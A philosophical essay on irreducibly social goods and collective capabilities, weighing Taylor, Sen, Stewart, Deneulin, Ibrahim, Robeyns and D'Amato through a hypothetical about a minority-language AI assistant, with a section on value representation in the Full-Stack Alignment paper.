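She could mean that everyone receives the whole language. Economists call a good public if suppliers can't keep anyone from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Levy, in *All Good Things*, gives the example of clean air and points out that people still consume it individually, because each person breathes separately. The case for providing it rests on the total benefit to everyone who breathes it. Club Troppo's *Culture and language as public goods* (2020) also classes languages as public goods, compares them to an operating system for our lives together, and notes that economics textbooks rarely mention them.

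A language fits the definition fairly well, since speaking it does not use it up and the families could hardly stop a neighbour from learning it. A river fits only in part, because everyone can enjoy the view at once, but the next farm can't use water that one farm has pumped out. A code of gestures may not fit at all. If the families have a greeting that shows who belongs, it works only as long as outsiders don't use it.

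She could also mean that the language exists only because people share a practice, which is the idea behind what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls irreducibly social goods. The language and the greeting would disappear if everyone forgot them, while the river would keep flowing (though it would stop being holy, if it was). Taylor's point is stronger than the familiar one about networks. Levy notes that a telephone becomes more useful as more people have one, but it is still a telephone when there is nobody to call. By contrast, a sound is a word only if someone has understood it.

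Finally, she could mean that the language has value beyond its value to any member of the community. Some of this value would remain even after the council had counted everyone, including outsiders. The river's value to people downstream and to the fish is different, because a council can include it by counting more stakeholders. To test the claim, suppose that the last speaker dies content and that no one else, then or later, would have cared about the language. Some people think the world has still lost something valuable, and others can't see what the loss would consist of. Fewer people would see such a loss if the greeting disappeared, although it depends on shared practice just as much as the language does. So even someone who accepts that a good exists only through shared practice may reasonably doubt that it has this further value.

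### Taylor's argument

Taylor presented his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" in 1986 and included it in his book *Philosophical Arguments* (1995). In it, he criticizes the form of utilitarianism common in welfare economics. *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos* (Helfer and Camati, 2019) lists the three assumptions he finds in this utilitarianism: the consequences of an action determine its worth, people's satisfaction measures those consequences, and the satisfaction always belongs to individuals. Taylor most wants to reject the last assumption, which he calls atomism.

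He accepts that atomism works for some goods. A dam is good because it keeps houses from flooding, and we can divide that effect into saving house A, saving house B, and so on. Helfer and Camati call such goods convergent. Heroism is different, because nobody can be a hero unless a culture recognises certain acts as heroic. Equality and frankness also depend on a culture in which people understand them as worth having.

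Taylor supports this with an argument about language. A Neolithic village could not have built a pyramid, because it lacked the labour. It also could not have described anyone as "sophisticated", because its language lacked that concept and the contrasts that would give it meaning. Taylor calls things like building a pyramid plain events and things like describing someone as sophisticated meaning events. He borrows the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between a language as a shared system (*langue*) and particular acts of speech (*parole*). Individuals' acts of speech change the system over time, but each act relies on a system that no individual could set up alone. Taylor thinks social roles, laws and offices work the same way.

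Taylor identifies two kinds of irreducibly social good. One is a culture that makes certain actions, feelings and ways of life possible. The other is a good that partly consists in people's shared understanding of its value, such as friendship. Two people who enjoy each other's company are not yet friends if neither knows the feeling is mutual. Hoipkemier (2018) summarises Taylor's idea of a common good as something good "for us" rather than simply for me and for you.

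The argument has three steps:

1. Some goods exist only against a background of common understandings.
2. Nobody can break such a good down into individual occurrences, because each occurrence is what it is only because of that background.
3. So the value of the good is not the sum of its benefits to individuals.

Taylor also rejects the view that a culture is valuable only as a means to the experiences it gives individuals. If the dam were too expensive, the town could get the same result by moving the houses. But no substitute for a culture could produce the same virtues and experiences, because they are what they are only within that culture. Rothfork's *Notes, Questions & Answers & #7* quotes Taylor's conclusion that if those experiences are worth cultivating, we should foster the cultures too, "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

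### Structures of living together

Gore (1997) applied Taylor's idea to Sen's capability approach in *Irreducibly social goods and the informational basis of Amartya Sen's capability approach*. Gore argued that the approach requires us to judge how good a state of affairs is entirely from properties of individuals, such as their functionings and capabilities. If Taylor is right, such a judgment leaves out irreducibly social goods.

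Frances Stewart and Séverine Deneulin (2002) developed the criticism in an article on Sen's contribution to development thinking. They used the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's term "structures of living together" for the institutions and customs of a particular historical community. These structures make individual lives possible, but are more than the relations between any two members of the community. Stewart and Deneulin wanted development economists to evaluate these structures directly, as well as what individuals can do.

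They had three reasons. First, living well with other people is part of a good life, so the structures matter in themselves. Second, the structures help determine which capabilities individuals have. Third, the structures shape what people come to value, including whether people choose things worth choosing.

Deneulin's later work develops each of these. *The capability approach and the politics of a social conception of wellbeing* (Deneulin and McGregor, 2010) proposes replacing Sen's aim of "living well" with "living well together". It argues that people need social meanings both to decide what to do and to judge how satisfied they are with the result. *Beyond individual freedom and agency* (Deneulin, 2008) shows how structures affect capabilities by describing an evening in a village in the Bri-Bri indigenous reserve in Costa Rica. A young woman there had received state university support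 to put the Bri-Bri language into writing and record her people's legends. An elderly farmer said that when he fell ill in the 1970s, a helicopter took him to a city hospital, where he received free treatment for many weeks without improving, and that a traditional healer then cured him. Each of them could do something because of an institution or tradition that neither had created. *Public Goods, Global Public Goods and the Common Good* (Deneulin and Townsend, 2007) goes further, saying that the good life dwells in the lives of communities as well as in individual lives, which comes close to the claim about value beyond any member.

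Sen replied that he had never treated people as detached from their society. Stewart and Deneulin conceded that structures of living together can oppress people, and this matters a great deal for their proposal. Suppose the farm families have a custom that only the oldest man in each house speaks at meetings. The custom is stable, everyone understands it, and it gives the community a clear voice. We can't explain what is wrong with it without mentioning the women and younger men who never get to speak, so an evaluator who looked only at how well the structure held together would have no reason to object.

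Helfer and Camati accept Taylor's case against atomism but similarly object that he gives no test for deciding which collective claims a society should grant. Their example is Quebec, where the children of French speakers may attend public schools only in French, to help the language survive. Taylor would allow a society to pursue such an aim if it protects fundamental liberties, though it may restrict lesser privileges for strong reasons. Helfer and Camati doubt that this is enough, because communities that reject human rights may not accept the limit, and it is hard to impose it on them under a theory that bases value on each community's own understandings. They also observe that friendship and love are irreducibly social but give nobody a reason for collective rights or public policy.

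### From what a good is to what it is worth

The first two steps of Taylor's argument seem right for a language. But they concern how the good exists, while the conclusion concerns its value. The argument therefore needs a further premise, something like "if nobody can divide a good, nobody can say what it is worth to each person". That premise is false. A friendship exists only between people, but one friend may depend on it much more than the other.

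The benefits of a collective good can be divided among individuals even when the credit for sustaining it can't. Suppose two sisters are the last speakers of a language, and being able to talk in it is worth 5 to each of them, for a total benefit of 10. If either sister stopped speaking it, both would lose the whole benefit, so each sister's participation accounts for all 10. Adding their contributions gives 20, twice what the language is worth to them. As Taylor's second step would lead us to expect, we can't divide up the credit for keeping the language going, but the benefits still add up, 5 for each sister.

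Taylor's point about instruments doesn't show that a culture has value beyond its value to individuals either. A culture can be part of a good life rather than just a means to one, and its value then still lies in the lives of the people who take part. Ruth Abbey, whom Helfer and Camati quote on Taylor, says that irreducibly social goods are up to a point goods for individuals, who experience and enjoy them. Taylor thinks it is a mistake to see them as *only* that. But if all he means is that individuals can't produce or understand these goods alone, an individualist can agree with him and still ask each person what the good does for her.

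The difference matters in practice. Suppose the council asks five members of the language community how much the new version of the assistant would improve or worsen their lives, and assume for now that their answers can be compared.

| Member | Value of the language tool |
|---|---|
| A grandmother who struggles to describe symptoms in the majority language | 6 |
| Her neighbour, who has the same difficulty | 6 |
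| A father who wants his children to hear the language every day | 6 |
| An interpreter whom the clinic would no longer need to pay | −4 |
| A woman whose family stories are in the recordings and who never wanted outsiders to hear them | −4 |

The sum is 10 and the mean is 2. A council could correctly record that "the language community gains 10" or "the average member gains 2", but it would record the same figures if all five members gained 2, and here two of them lose. The language is as indivisible as Taylor says, and the tool would exist for everyone or for no one, so the community needs a collective decision. It does not follow that the community has a single value for the council to write down. Calhoun (1998), in *The public good as a social and cultural project*, argues more generally that seeing the public good as a simple unity would usually be misleading, even for small local communities.

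Someone who believes the language has value beyond its benefit to any member could add a separate entry for it to the table. The council would then need to know how large the entry should be. An entry of 3 would change little, while an entry of 100 would outweigh anything the interpreter and the other woman could say. The members can't settle the number by reporting how much they would benefit, because the entry is supposed to cover whatever their benefits leave out. They could say what they believe the language is worth in itself, but these beliefs are judgements, and the five may disagree about them as well. The entry might also count the language's survival twice, since part of the father's 6 presumably reflects his hope that the language will survive.

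The extra value may still exist, but the council should probably show any entry for it next to the five answers, so that nobody mistakes that value for something the members gain.

### Samuelson's condition

Economists have a standard way of valuing an indivisible good person by person. Paul Samuelson set it out in 1954. For an ordinary good such as bread, people pay the same price and buy different amounts. For a public good, everyone gets the same amount and people differ in how much they value it. So the right amount is the one at which the benefits of a little more, added up over everybody, equal the cost of a little more:

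MB₁(q) + MB₂(q) + … + MBₙ(q) = MC(q)

Here q is the amount of the good, MB₁(q) is the most the first person would give up for one more unit, and MC(q) is what that unit costs.

Suppose three families want the assistant to include recorded stories. When there are already q hours of them, the families value another hour at 10 − q, 8 − q and 6 − q, and each hour costs 9 to record and transcribe. These values sum to 24 − 3q, so Samuelson's condition is met at five hours, when the families value another hour at 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. If each family bought recordings separately, the first would pay for one hour and the other two for none. The condition therefore explains why communities get too little of such goods when everyone acts alone, without including any value to the community as such.

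The condition also covers members who lose, since the interpreter's −4 is added to the sum like any other score. If the five scores were amounts of money, the three members who gain could pay the other two 4 each and still have 10 left between them. But the condition does not require these payments, and without them the two remain worse off. Money also may not make up for the loss of privacy. Anomaly argues in *Public goods and government action* that economic reasoning about what markets fail to supply cannot by itself justify government provision, and that anyone who defends it must also make moral judgements about what governments are for. Likewise, the council can use the condition to work out how many hours of recordings would be efficient, but not to decide whether it may tax the interpreter to pay for them.

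Samuelson also pointed out a practical problem. If the families' shares of the cost depend on what they say the recordings are worth, each has a reason to understate their value. With five hours recorded, the first family values another hour at 5, but if it claimed to value that hour at only 1, it would still hear whatever stories were recorded.

### When the good forms the values

The condition takes people's valuations as given. Stewart and Deneulin's third reason, that structures shape what people value, is a problem for the condition because a language affects how much its speakers value it.

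Suppose a grandchild of the farm families who grows up speaking the language will value it at 8 as an adult, one who doesn't will value it at 1, and teaching costs 5 per child on the same scale. If the council skips the lessons and later asks the grown children, it will find that they each value the language at 1 and conclude that it was right not to spend the money. If it pays for the lessons, it will find a value of 8 and also conclude that it was right. Samuelson's condition gives a different answer in each case and no way to choose between them. Rothfork draws a related lesson from Taylor, that nobody can tell how worthwhile music or physics will be before spending years on it, and by then the activity has changed the person judging it.

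An economist can accept this without assuming a collective mind. Desmarais Tremblay (2021) quotes a passage on merit goods, which a community supports because of its shared values even where its members' own preferences differ. According to the passage, common values may come from a long history of interaction among individuals, so the notion of an "organic community" is not needed. On that view, the children's values come from their community, but each child still receives the benefit of the lessons.

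This seems to me the strongest part of the case against simply adding up preferences, but it supports less than Stewart and Deneulin want.

The council has to decide which of a child's possible valuations to use, and it can't do that by asking people what they want today. It could still decide child by child, by comparing the life each would have with and without the language. It also can't assume that the later valuation is better. The custom that lets only the oldest men speak at meetings forms people's values in the same way, and a woman who grew up with it may sincerely say that it suits her.

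### Collective goods in Full-Stack Alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that developers should align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, because a system that perfectly serves a company can still harm society if the company's goals are bad. The paper attributes much of the difficulty to how developers represent values. Most methods use preferences or utility functions, while others, such as written constitutions, use plain text.

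They object that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, records what someone chose but not why, and turns social meanings into private benefits. Their example of the last problem is bowing in greeting. In a culture with the practice, people bow to express respect, but a model built on preferences has to explain bowing either as something people happen to enjoy or as a way of getting something else. This is close to Taylor's distinction between meaning events and plain events, and they draw on his work elsewhere in the paper.

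The paper states this complaint more strongly in a table than in its main text. The table lists "Cannot model shared norms" among the problems with preference models. The main text concedes that such models "can technically model social phenomena", for example by giving people preferences about how others fare or about their own social roles. It objects that these devices fit badly and that, in some cases, no individual preference ordering can represent how people decide, such as when they ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do, or what their group should do. This more careful version is easier to defend. The five members' scores do represent the language tool, in that they record what it does for each person, but they don't record that the woman with the family stories objects to outsiders hearing them.

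Edelman and colleagues also claim that communities get too few public goods partly because the models in use have no clear way to represent collective values. In their example, political debate about schools settles on test scores, and nobody manages to express a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. This explanation is plausible for goals that people struggle to put into words, but less so for the recorded stories, where the families know what they want but each would rather the others paid. A richer description of their values would not remove that incentive, although families who asked what would happen if nobody paid might decide to pay their share.

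They think plain text is little better, because it doesn't show how one principle relates to another. They cite "The AI should be fun", a statement from Anthropic's public consultation, which they say nobody could apply consistently.

Their alternative is what they call thick models of value, which put some structure on what can count as a value or a norm while leaving people free to disagree about which to hold. They describe four ways to do this:

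- Restrict what values are about, for instance by accepting only things that are part of living well. "Acquiring wealth" would not qualify, because it is a means to something else.
- Require a link to real practice, so that a norm counts only if a community actually follows or accepts it.
- Test values and norms for fitness, such as whether a value holds up from many people's standpoints or whether people could justify a norm to one another.
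- Accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an error or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should come first.

The custom about who speaks at meetings fares differently under these tests. It easily passes the test of practice, since the families follow it, but it might fail the test of justification if the women and younger men could reasonably reject it. Edelman and colleagues note that many theories combine several of the four, but they don't specify which should prevail when two conflict, which is the question that matters for an oppressive structure.

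Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, from earlier work by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up focusing on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. The method links the values according to these judgements, and an algorithm picks the ones participants collectively regard as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

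The figure is encouraging for a question that usually divides people, but it measures whether participants accepted the procedure and is not evidence that the procedure represents a collective good. Each input is one person's interview answer or judgement about wisdom, so the algorithm is an aggregation rule. Edelman and colleagues list its formal properties among the open questions. The method also collects considerations for choosing a response, but does not record who gains or loses from the choice.

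Interviews of this kind could still help with the language tool. They might reveal that the woman objects to outsiders hearing her family's stories, not to the tool itself. The supplier could then leave those recordings out, and her −4 might rise to zero or above. The interpreter would still lose her income, and the council would still have to decide whether the others' gains justify that.

In their comparison of the three approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "Still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Some pieces exist, including formal models in which AI agents learn norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. Such an agent might work out that the farm families' greeting is a norm, but it would not learn from this what the greeting is worth, or to whom. Edelman and colleagues also list as an open problem how an economic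 system could take account of people whose flourishing depends on their community's well-being.

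## Group capabilities and the individual as the unit of concern

Even if a shared language benefits its speakers unequally, together they can do things none of them can do alone. Suppose forty farm families speak the language, and the supplier needs recordings from at least thirty of them to build the new version of the assistant. A family that offers its recordings alone gets nothing. If the families form an association and thirty of them take part, every speaker gets an assistant that understands her.

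Scholars of the capability approach disagree about who has this capability. Sen would say that the speakers have it, because each can now do something she couldn't do before. His answer fits ethical individualism, the view that only individuals are the ultimate units of moral concern. Since 2002, several critics have argued that groups have capabilities of their own, and some that groups also matter morally in their own right.

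### What groups do for their members

In *Collective Capabilities, Culture, and Amartya Sen's Development as Freedom* (2002), the sociologist Peter Evans argued that individual capabilities depend on collective ones. People usually have to organise to get what they value, and they also work out what they value with others. Evans thought Sen had said too little about power over both processes. He called centralised control of the culture that shapes people's preferences a subtle form of unfreedom, and warned that without collective mobilisation, elections too easily become "a hollow farce".

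The farm families could get the new assistant through an association, and their grandchildren could come to value the language there.

Stewart's *Groups and Capabilities* (2005) describes three ways in which groups affect their members, and her 2004 conference paper of the same name gives examples of each. Membership can improve or worsen a person's life directly. For example, an association of sex workers in Calcutta gave its members more self-respect, apart from any practical benefits it won for them. People also feel better or worse depending on how their group is doing, as parents do when their children succeed and football supporters do when their team loses.

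Groups are also useful as means to other ends. Some solve problems that markets do not. In Sri Lanka, farmers who managed irrigation together shared water with farmers downstream, including those from a different ethnic group, and harvested a better-than-average rice crop during the 1997 drought. Other groups try to win their members a larger share of resources or power, which can provoke violent opposition. The Farmers Federation in Thailand campaigned to enforce land rights for the landless, and collapsed after assassins killed 21 of its leading members.

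Stewart's third point is that groups influence what people value, as she and Deneulin had already argued about structures of living together. She sees a difficulty here, because if groups shape everybody's judgement, it is unclear who can judge which groups shape it well. To proceed, she assumes that we already know which capabilities are valuable and classifies groups as good or bad by whether they encourage people to pursue them. Groups are therefore very important to her analysis, but she judges them by their effects on what individuals choose and can do, which an ethical individualist would also want to know.

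### Stewart's group capabilities as averages

It is less clear what Stewart means by a group capability. In the 2004 paper, she writes that group capabilities are made up of individual ones and that "they are the average of the capabilities" of the group's members. But Solava Ibrahim, another scholar of the approach, reports in a 2013 essay that for Stewart they are not simply a sum or average. The two descriptions can't both be complete definitions of the same thing.

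Stewart's own wording favours treating a group's capabilities as an average of what its members have. The abstract of the 2005 article describes capabilities as "beings and doings of individuals" and says that her argument is consistent with Sen's approach. Ibrahim may have been thinking of Stewart's other claims, such as that the ability to form groups is a capability for poor people, or that a group's low standing can hurt members who are doing well. An average alone would not capture either of these.

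The context of the 2004 sentence also explains why Stewart would use an average. Her subject was the causes of violent conflict, which she thought included inequalities between groups, or "horizontal inequalities". In Northern Ireland, Catholics were roughly 40% of the population but only 8% of the police force, so a non-Catholic was more than seven times as likely as a Catholic to be in the police. Each group's rate of police membership is an average over individuals, but the low Catholic rate could cause resentment even among Catholics who had never wanted to join, because they identified with the group.

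So a group average can help to explain what people do, even if it is a poor guide to how each of them is faring. Stewart wanted researchers and governments to study group capabilities for both purposes, but her case is stronger for explaining what people do. A government that wants to prevent a conflict needs to know which groups have fallen behind, but it doesn't have to assume that a group can be better or worse off apart from its members.

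### Capabilities that people create together

Ibrahim (2006), in *From Individual to Collective Capabilities*, developed a different idea by studying self-help among the poor. In *Collective Agency*, a later chapter, she argues from the fact that people with little capital of any kind often can't reach their goals alone but may reach them by pooling what they have. In her 2013 essay in Leßmann and Roche's *Collectivity in the Capability Approach*, an issue of a bulletin for capability scholars, she defines collective capabilities as those that result from people acting as agents together, that benefit both the individuals and the group, and that no individual could have or achieve alone.

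The farm families' new access to the assistant seems to fit, but Stewart's averages do not, because a group can have an average income or life expectancy even if its members have never acted together.

Ibrahim accepts that collective capabilities can be harmful or benefit members unequally. She therefore sets conditions for creating them:

- Members take part freely and not under coercion.
- The benefits need not be equal, but any inequality should not come from deliberate exclusion, and every member should have the same opportunity to choose among the new capabilities, which should be valuable ones.
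- The capabilities come from members acting together for goals they value, and this leaves them able to gain further capabilities.
- Members feel responsible for one another, and the group preserves their personal rights and freedoms.
- The individual remains an important unit of analysis, but evaluators also look at the group.

The second condition allows inequality that arises because members differ in how well they can turn the new capabilities into functionings. This is odd, because Sen developed the approach partly to expose such differences. Suppose the assistant uses the old language only in writing, and one grandmother never learned to read it. Nobody has excluded her, but on Sen's account she lacks the capability, while on Ibrahim's she seems to share in a collective capability that she can't use. If some members can't benefit from a collective capability, it works more like a resource,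 such as the bicycle that gives no transport to a person without legs.

Ibrahim also says that a collective capability can change while individual capabilities stay the same, because the collective capability depends on how people interact. She might mean that the families' separate skills and resources haven't changed but cooperation now lets them achieve more. That is plausible, but then each family's real options have grown. She might instead mean that the group has gained something although nobody's options have changed. An ethical individualist would ask why that should count as a gain.

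### Sen's reply

Sen agreed with much of this. In *Response to commentaries* (2002), he replied to Evans and to Stewart and Deneulin, and accepted that people rarely gain freedom through individual effort alone and that culture can subtly shape what they want. But he called the capabilities that come from social interaction "socially dependent individual capabilities". On this view, the grandmother's ability to describe her symptoms in her own language is hers, even though it depends on thirty families, a supplier and a council.

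Sen did accept that a few capabilities are collective. Ibrahim reports that he limited these to humanity at large, such as the capability to cut child mortality drastically, but Sen's own examples are broader. D'Amato (2017), in *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice*, quotes him on the capability of a nuclear power to kill the world's population and that of Hutu activists to decimate the Tutsis. Sen explains that the second is collective because it "is not a part of any individual Hutu's life". His test is therefore whether an ability is part of somebody's life, not how large the group is. Only many people together can cut child mortality, while surviving to the age of five is part of a particular child's life.

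In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen gave two more reasons to focus on individuals. People belong to many groups at once, so no single group can stand for all of a person's concerns, and some groups restrict their members' freedom. He also accused critics such as Deneulin of failing to separate the individual characteristics that the capability approach evaluates from the social influences on them. If a custom prevents a woman from speaking at meetings, for example, the custom is a social influence, and her inability to speak is the characteristic to evaluate.

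Sen had also replied in 2002 that Stewart and Deneulin's call for a more realistic view of democracy was in tension with their call for less reliance on individualism. He had a point, at least if a realistic view includes noticing who has no influence, because that requires looking at individuals.

John Davis, whose essay appears in the same bulletin as Ibrahim's, uses the word "we" to explain how a person can identify deeply with a group and still be a separate unit. When the interpreter says "we want our children to speak it", she commits herself to a group but is still the one speaking. Davis adds that people can identify with a group as a whole or through a particular role in it, such as being the eldest daughter. Two members can therefore be equally attached to the group and have quite different responsibilities.

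Sen's reply works well against the claim that individual capabilities depend on groups, because a person's capability can depend on a group without also belonging to the group. It is a weaker answer to those who think that groups have value of their own. D'Amato complains that Sen overlooks this part of Deneulin's argument and treats her as merely repeating what he already believed about social influence.

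### Three kinds of individualism

Part of the trouble is that critics use "individualism" for different claims. In *The Capability Approach: A Theoretical Survey* (2005), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reviews the debate and distinguishes three of them.

- Ethical individualism concerns what ultimately matters, and holds that only individuals do.
- Methodological individualism concerns explanation, and holds that individuals and their properties are enough to explain everything that happens in society.
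- Ontological individualism concerns what exists, and holds that a society is nothing more than its individuals and their properties.

Robeyns thinks the capability approach needs only ethical individualism. Someone can hold that view and still believe that languages and institutions really exist and that nobody can explain people's choices without them, as long as they think these things matter because of what they do for people. Evans and Stewart's evidence therefore counts against methodological individualism, and Taylor's argument that some goods are irreducibly social counts against ontological individualism, but neither refutes ethical individualism without a separate argument about value.

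Robeyns also accepts the term "collective capability", but only for capabilities that people can't have unless a group acts. In a section of her 2017 book, which appears online as LibreTexts' *Collective capabilities*, she contrasts learning a foreign language with winning the vote. A language learner needs other people, or at least the books and recordings they have made, but doesn't need a group to act. People without the vote can't win it individually, and it took the women's movement, the civil rights movement in the United States and the anti-apartheid movement in South Africa to secure it for them. Robeyns also sees a practical reason to keep the idea, since movements for disability rights, women's rights and indigenous rights already use it.

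But individuals enjoy what the movements win, so she classes collective capabilities as a subset of personal capabilities. (She says "personal" because "individual" makes some readers think of people living alone on islands.) On her account, the farm families' access to the assistant is a collective capability because it took thirty families to obtain it. It is also a personal capability of each speaker who can use it.

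Robeyns's distinction describes how people obtain a capability more than the capability itself. A woman born long after the suffrage campaign can vote without having campaigned, and so can a woman whose grandmother opposed the campaign. For someone measuring how well people are doing today, their capability is the same as any other voter's. How women won the vote matters to someone asking how to extend it to others, or how people might lose it if nobody organised to defend it.

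She also warns against calling every important social process a capability. *Critiques and Debates*, another chapter of the book, applies this warning to Breena Holland's proposal to call the environment's ecological functioning a "meta-capability" because all other capabilities depend on it. Robeyns agrees that a minimum of such functioning is irreplaceable and thinks it may matter more than some capabilities. But a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and an ecosystem is a precondition for such opportunities. The same distinction applies to the structures of living together that Stewart and Deneulin wanted economists to evaluate, so an evaluator can examine a custom or institution closely without treating it as an end.

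D'Amato, who is on the collectivist side, has a similar complaint about Deneulin. He finds that she uses "collective capabilities" to mean freedoms, processes, structures and a national identity, and concludes that such capabilities can't be all of these things.

### What a group-level claim assumes

Sabina Alkire's objection is more specific than Sen's. Her *Using the Capability Approach* (2008) distinguishes evaluative analysis of what people can do now from prospective analysis of how to expand it. Her objection applies to evaluative analysis. Groups are still an obvious subject for prospective analysis, since people often need one to get what they want.

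A capability is a freedom that people have reason to value, so saying that a group has one implies that the freedom is valuable to the group. Alkire objects that this assumes "every member" who enjoyed the capability valued it. Saying that a group or structure provided a collective capability may then overlook "significant dis-benefits or heterogeneities", since the capability may leave some members worse off or affect members differently.

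For example, suppose the council reported that the language community had gained the capability to get health advice in its own language. This would be true of the grandmother, but it would leave out the interpreter and the woman with the family stories, who both lose. The council could add a line for each of them, but then the evaluation would come from those lines, and the original sentence would only name the project.

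Sometimes every member of a group gains, and Alkire does not claim that group-level statements always hide a loss. But the council can only find out whether every member gained by asking about each one.

Jürgen Volkert, writing in the same bulletin as Ibrahim, makes a related objection to calling what a group can do a "capability". He agrees with her that people need collective action, and focuses on sustainable development, where individuals acting alone often achieve too little. But one member may value a group's achievement because it makes her feel accepted, and another because she contributed to it. The other members may treat a third with disrespect in the process, which damages her capability to be respected. Since the outcome is valuable to some, irrelevant to others and harmful to the rest, Volkert denies that it can be a capability common to all members. He proposes "collective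 ability" for what a group can do, whether good or bad, and keeps "capability" for what its members can do and value.

Volkert also draws on Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group can form attitudes that differ from those of its members. Suppose the association appoints a committee of three and tells it to release the recordings only if they would be secure, would help patients, and could be deleted on request. The first member doubts that they would be secure, the second that they would help, and the third that the supplier would delete them. The committee votes on each condition separately, and each passes by two to one. The committee must therefore release the recordings, although each member believes that one condition is unmet and that the committee should refuse.

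D'Amato cites Pettit's work on such cases to support the view that groups can have agency. Volkert uses the same idea to argue that a group's ends are not its members' ends. Both may be right. If so, the argument supports Volkert's position more, because the further a group's decisions can depart from what its members think, the less an evaluator can learn from those decisions about how the members are faring.

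In reply to the critics, Ibrahim treats the importance of collective capabilities as settled and asks under what conditions people should create them. Groups may exploit or exclude people, but she doesn't think this cancels what groups can do for the poor. She notes that a lack of assets makes it hard for poor people to organise but also gives them a reason to try. She also says that many people in developing countries identify themselves as members of several communities and not as "individuals".

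Her conditions rule out coercion and deliberate exclusion and require the group to protect its members' rights, so they are a reasonable response to the charge that she ignores oppressive groups. To apply them, however, an evaluator has to find out whether each member joined freely, had the same opportunities and kept her rights, which is the information Alkire wanted. Ibrahim's point about identity doesn't remove the need for this information either. Someone who belongs to a language community, a church and a trade union may gain as a member of one and lose as a member of another, and only an account of her own life would include both.

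### The case for self-determination

The collectivists have a stronger case when the good is a community's power to govern itself. Robeyns reports that David Schlosberg and David Carruthers use the idea of collective capabilities to understand indigenous peoples' struggles for ecological justice. Michael Murphy (2014) argues that the political self-determination of indigenous groups is a collective capability and should be a central aim of development.

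Under Murphy's definition, which D'Amato quotes, a self-determining people is free to decide the character and boundaries of its political community, including who belongs and who may participate. It is also free to set up its own institutions for deliberating and deciding, and to make decisions without outside interference or domination. Murphy argues that collective and individual self-determination depend on each other, because only a community that freely determines itself makes individual self-determination possible.

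Self-determination is harder to divide among individuals than the vote. A state can let one neighbour vote and not the other, but it can't free one member of a community from outside rule while governing the community as before. Suppose an outside agency took over the affairs of an indigenous community of a thousand adults and made every decision exactly as the community would have. No one would have less food, land or schooling. Each person would lose one vote in a thousand, which would rarely have changed a result. If we added up these small losses of influence, we might conclude that little had happened, but many people would find that conclusion absurd.

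An ethical individualist can explain the loss without attributing it to the group. Each of the thousand now lives under rulers she didn't choose and can't remove, and that is a large change in her life even if her vote never decided anything. Sen's approach can account for this because it distinguishes getting the result one wants from having control over it. So ethical individualism gives a strong reason to support self-government, provided it counts the relationship between people and their rulers. A list that covered only health, schooling and income would omit that relationship.

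Murphy's definition also includes the power to decide who belongs. Suppose a community removes women who marry outsiders but keeps men who do the same. The community is exercising self-determination, and because a woman it removes is no longer a member, an account of what members have would omit her loss. Murphy would presumably object to the rule, since D'Amato describes him as wanting to guarantee freedom and democracy for both communities and individuals. But that objection relies on the woman's claim as an individual, which doesn't follow from the community's freedom.

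D'Amato wants to go further than Murphy. He sorts the collectivist arguments into five claims: (1) groups have real capabilities, just as persons do; (2) group capabilities determine which individual capabilities can arise; (3) groups shape what their members value; (4) groups are also valuable in themselves; and (5) the capability approach's near-exclusive individualism is therefore unjustified. Sen largely accepted the dependence claims, (2) and (3), but (4) conflicts with ethical individualism.

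D'Amato modifies the first claim. He agrees with Sen that groups do not have capabilities exactly as individuals do, but thinks they have something close enough. On his account, a group has agency when its actions have effects and others recognise them as the group's actions, as when a union goes on strike. The group need not have a mind. He thinks Costa Rican society can choose between democracy and dictatorship, much as a person chooses between ways of life, even if some citizens do not share the resulting intention. This seems a sensible account of how groups act, but a company's ability to act and be recognised for it does not give it a welfare that anyone should protect for its own sake.

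He supports the fourth claim largely with Deneulin's point that individual capabilities depend on structures of living together. But something can be necessary for a valuable thing without being valuable in itself, as Robeyns's discussion of ecosystems shows. Someone who holds the fourth claim needs a further reason, such as a conviction that a people's way of life would be worth preserving even if its end made nobody worse off.

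D'Amato's argument about respect is harder to dismiss. In a 2020 article, he proposes making ethical individualism optional, so that people who use the capability approach could also treat groups as valuable in themselves. He thinks Sen and Nussbaum present liberal values as universal even though institutions built on them have mainly belonged to comfortable citizens of rich countries. In his view, aid workers who make help conditional on individual freedom and democratic procedure may be imposing their own politics on people who need water or medicine. He wants aid workers to serve the aims communities choose for themselves, even if those communities don't choose democratically or value everyone's agency equally.

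Aid workers have good reason to be modest, since outsiders do misjudge other people's customs, but D'Amato's proposal still requires them to identify what the community has chosen. Suppose the oldest men in the farm families want the language tool and the women do not. An aid worker who accepts the men's answer as the community's sides with the men. If she also asks the women, she moves towards the equal participation that D'Amato does not want to require. She makes a political judgement in both cases, and leaving ethical individualism out of the theory only makes that judgement harder to see.

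Aid workers could also respect communities without making ethical individualism optional. They could defer to a community because they know too little to overrule it, because interference tends to make people worse off, or because its members value governing themselves. These reasons concern individuals, and they would support deference in most of the cases that worry D'Amato, though they would weaken if many members asked for outside help.

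### Disagreements about words and about value

Much of the dispute is about vocabulary. In the farm families' case, thirty families acted together, most speakers can now use the assistant in their own language, and two people are worse off. Even if the writers all agreed on these facts, they would describe them differently.

| Writer | Description of the families' new access |
|---|---|
| Ibrahim | A collective capability, if the group met her conditions |
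| Sen | A socially dependent individual capability of each speaker who can use the assistant |
| Robeyns | A personal capability that is also collective, because a group had to act to secure it |
| Volkert | A collective ability of the association, which gives capabilities to some members |

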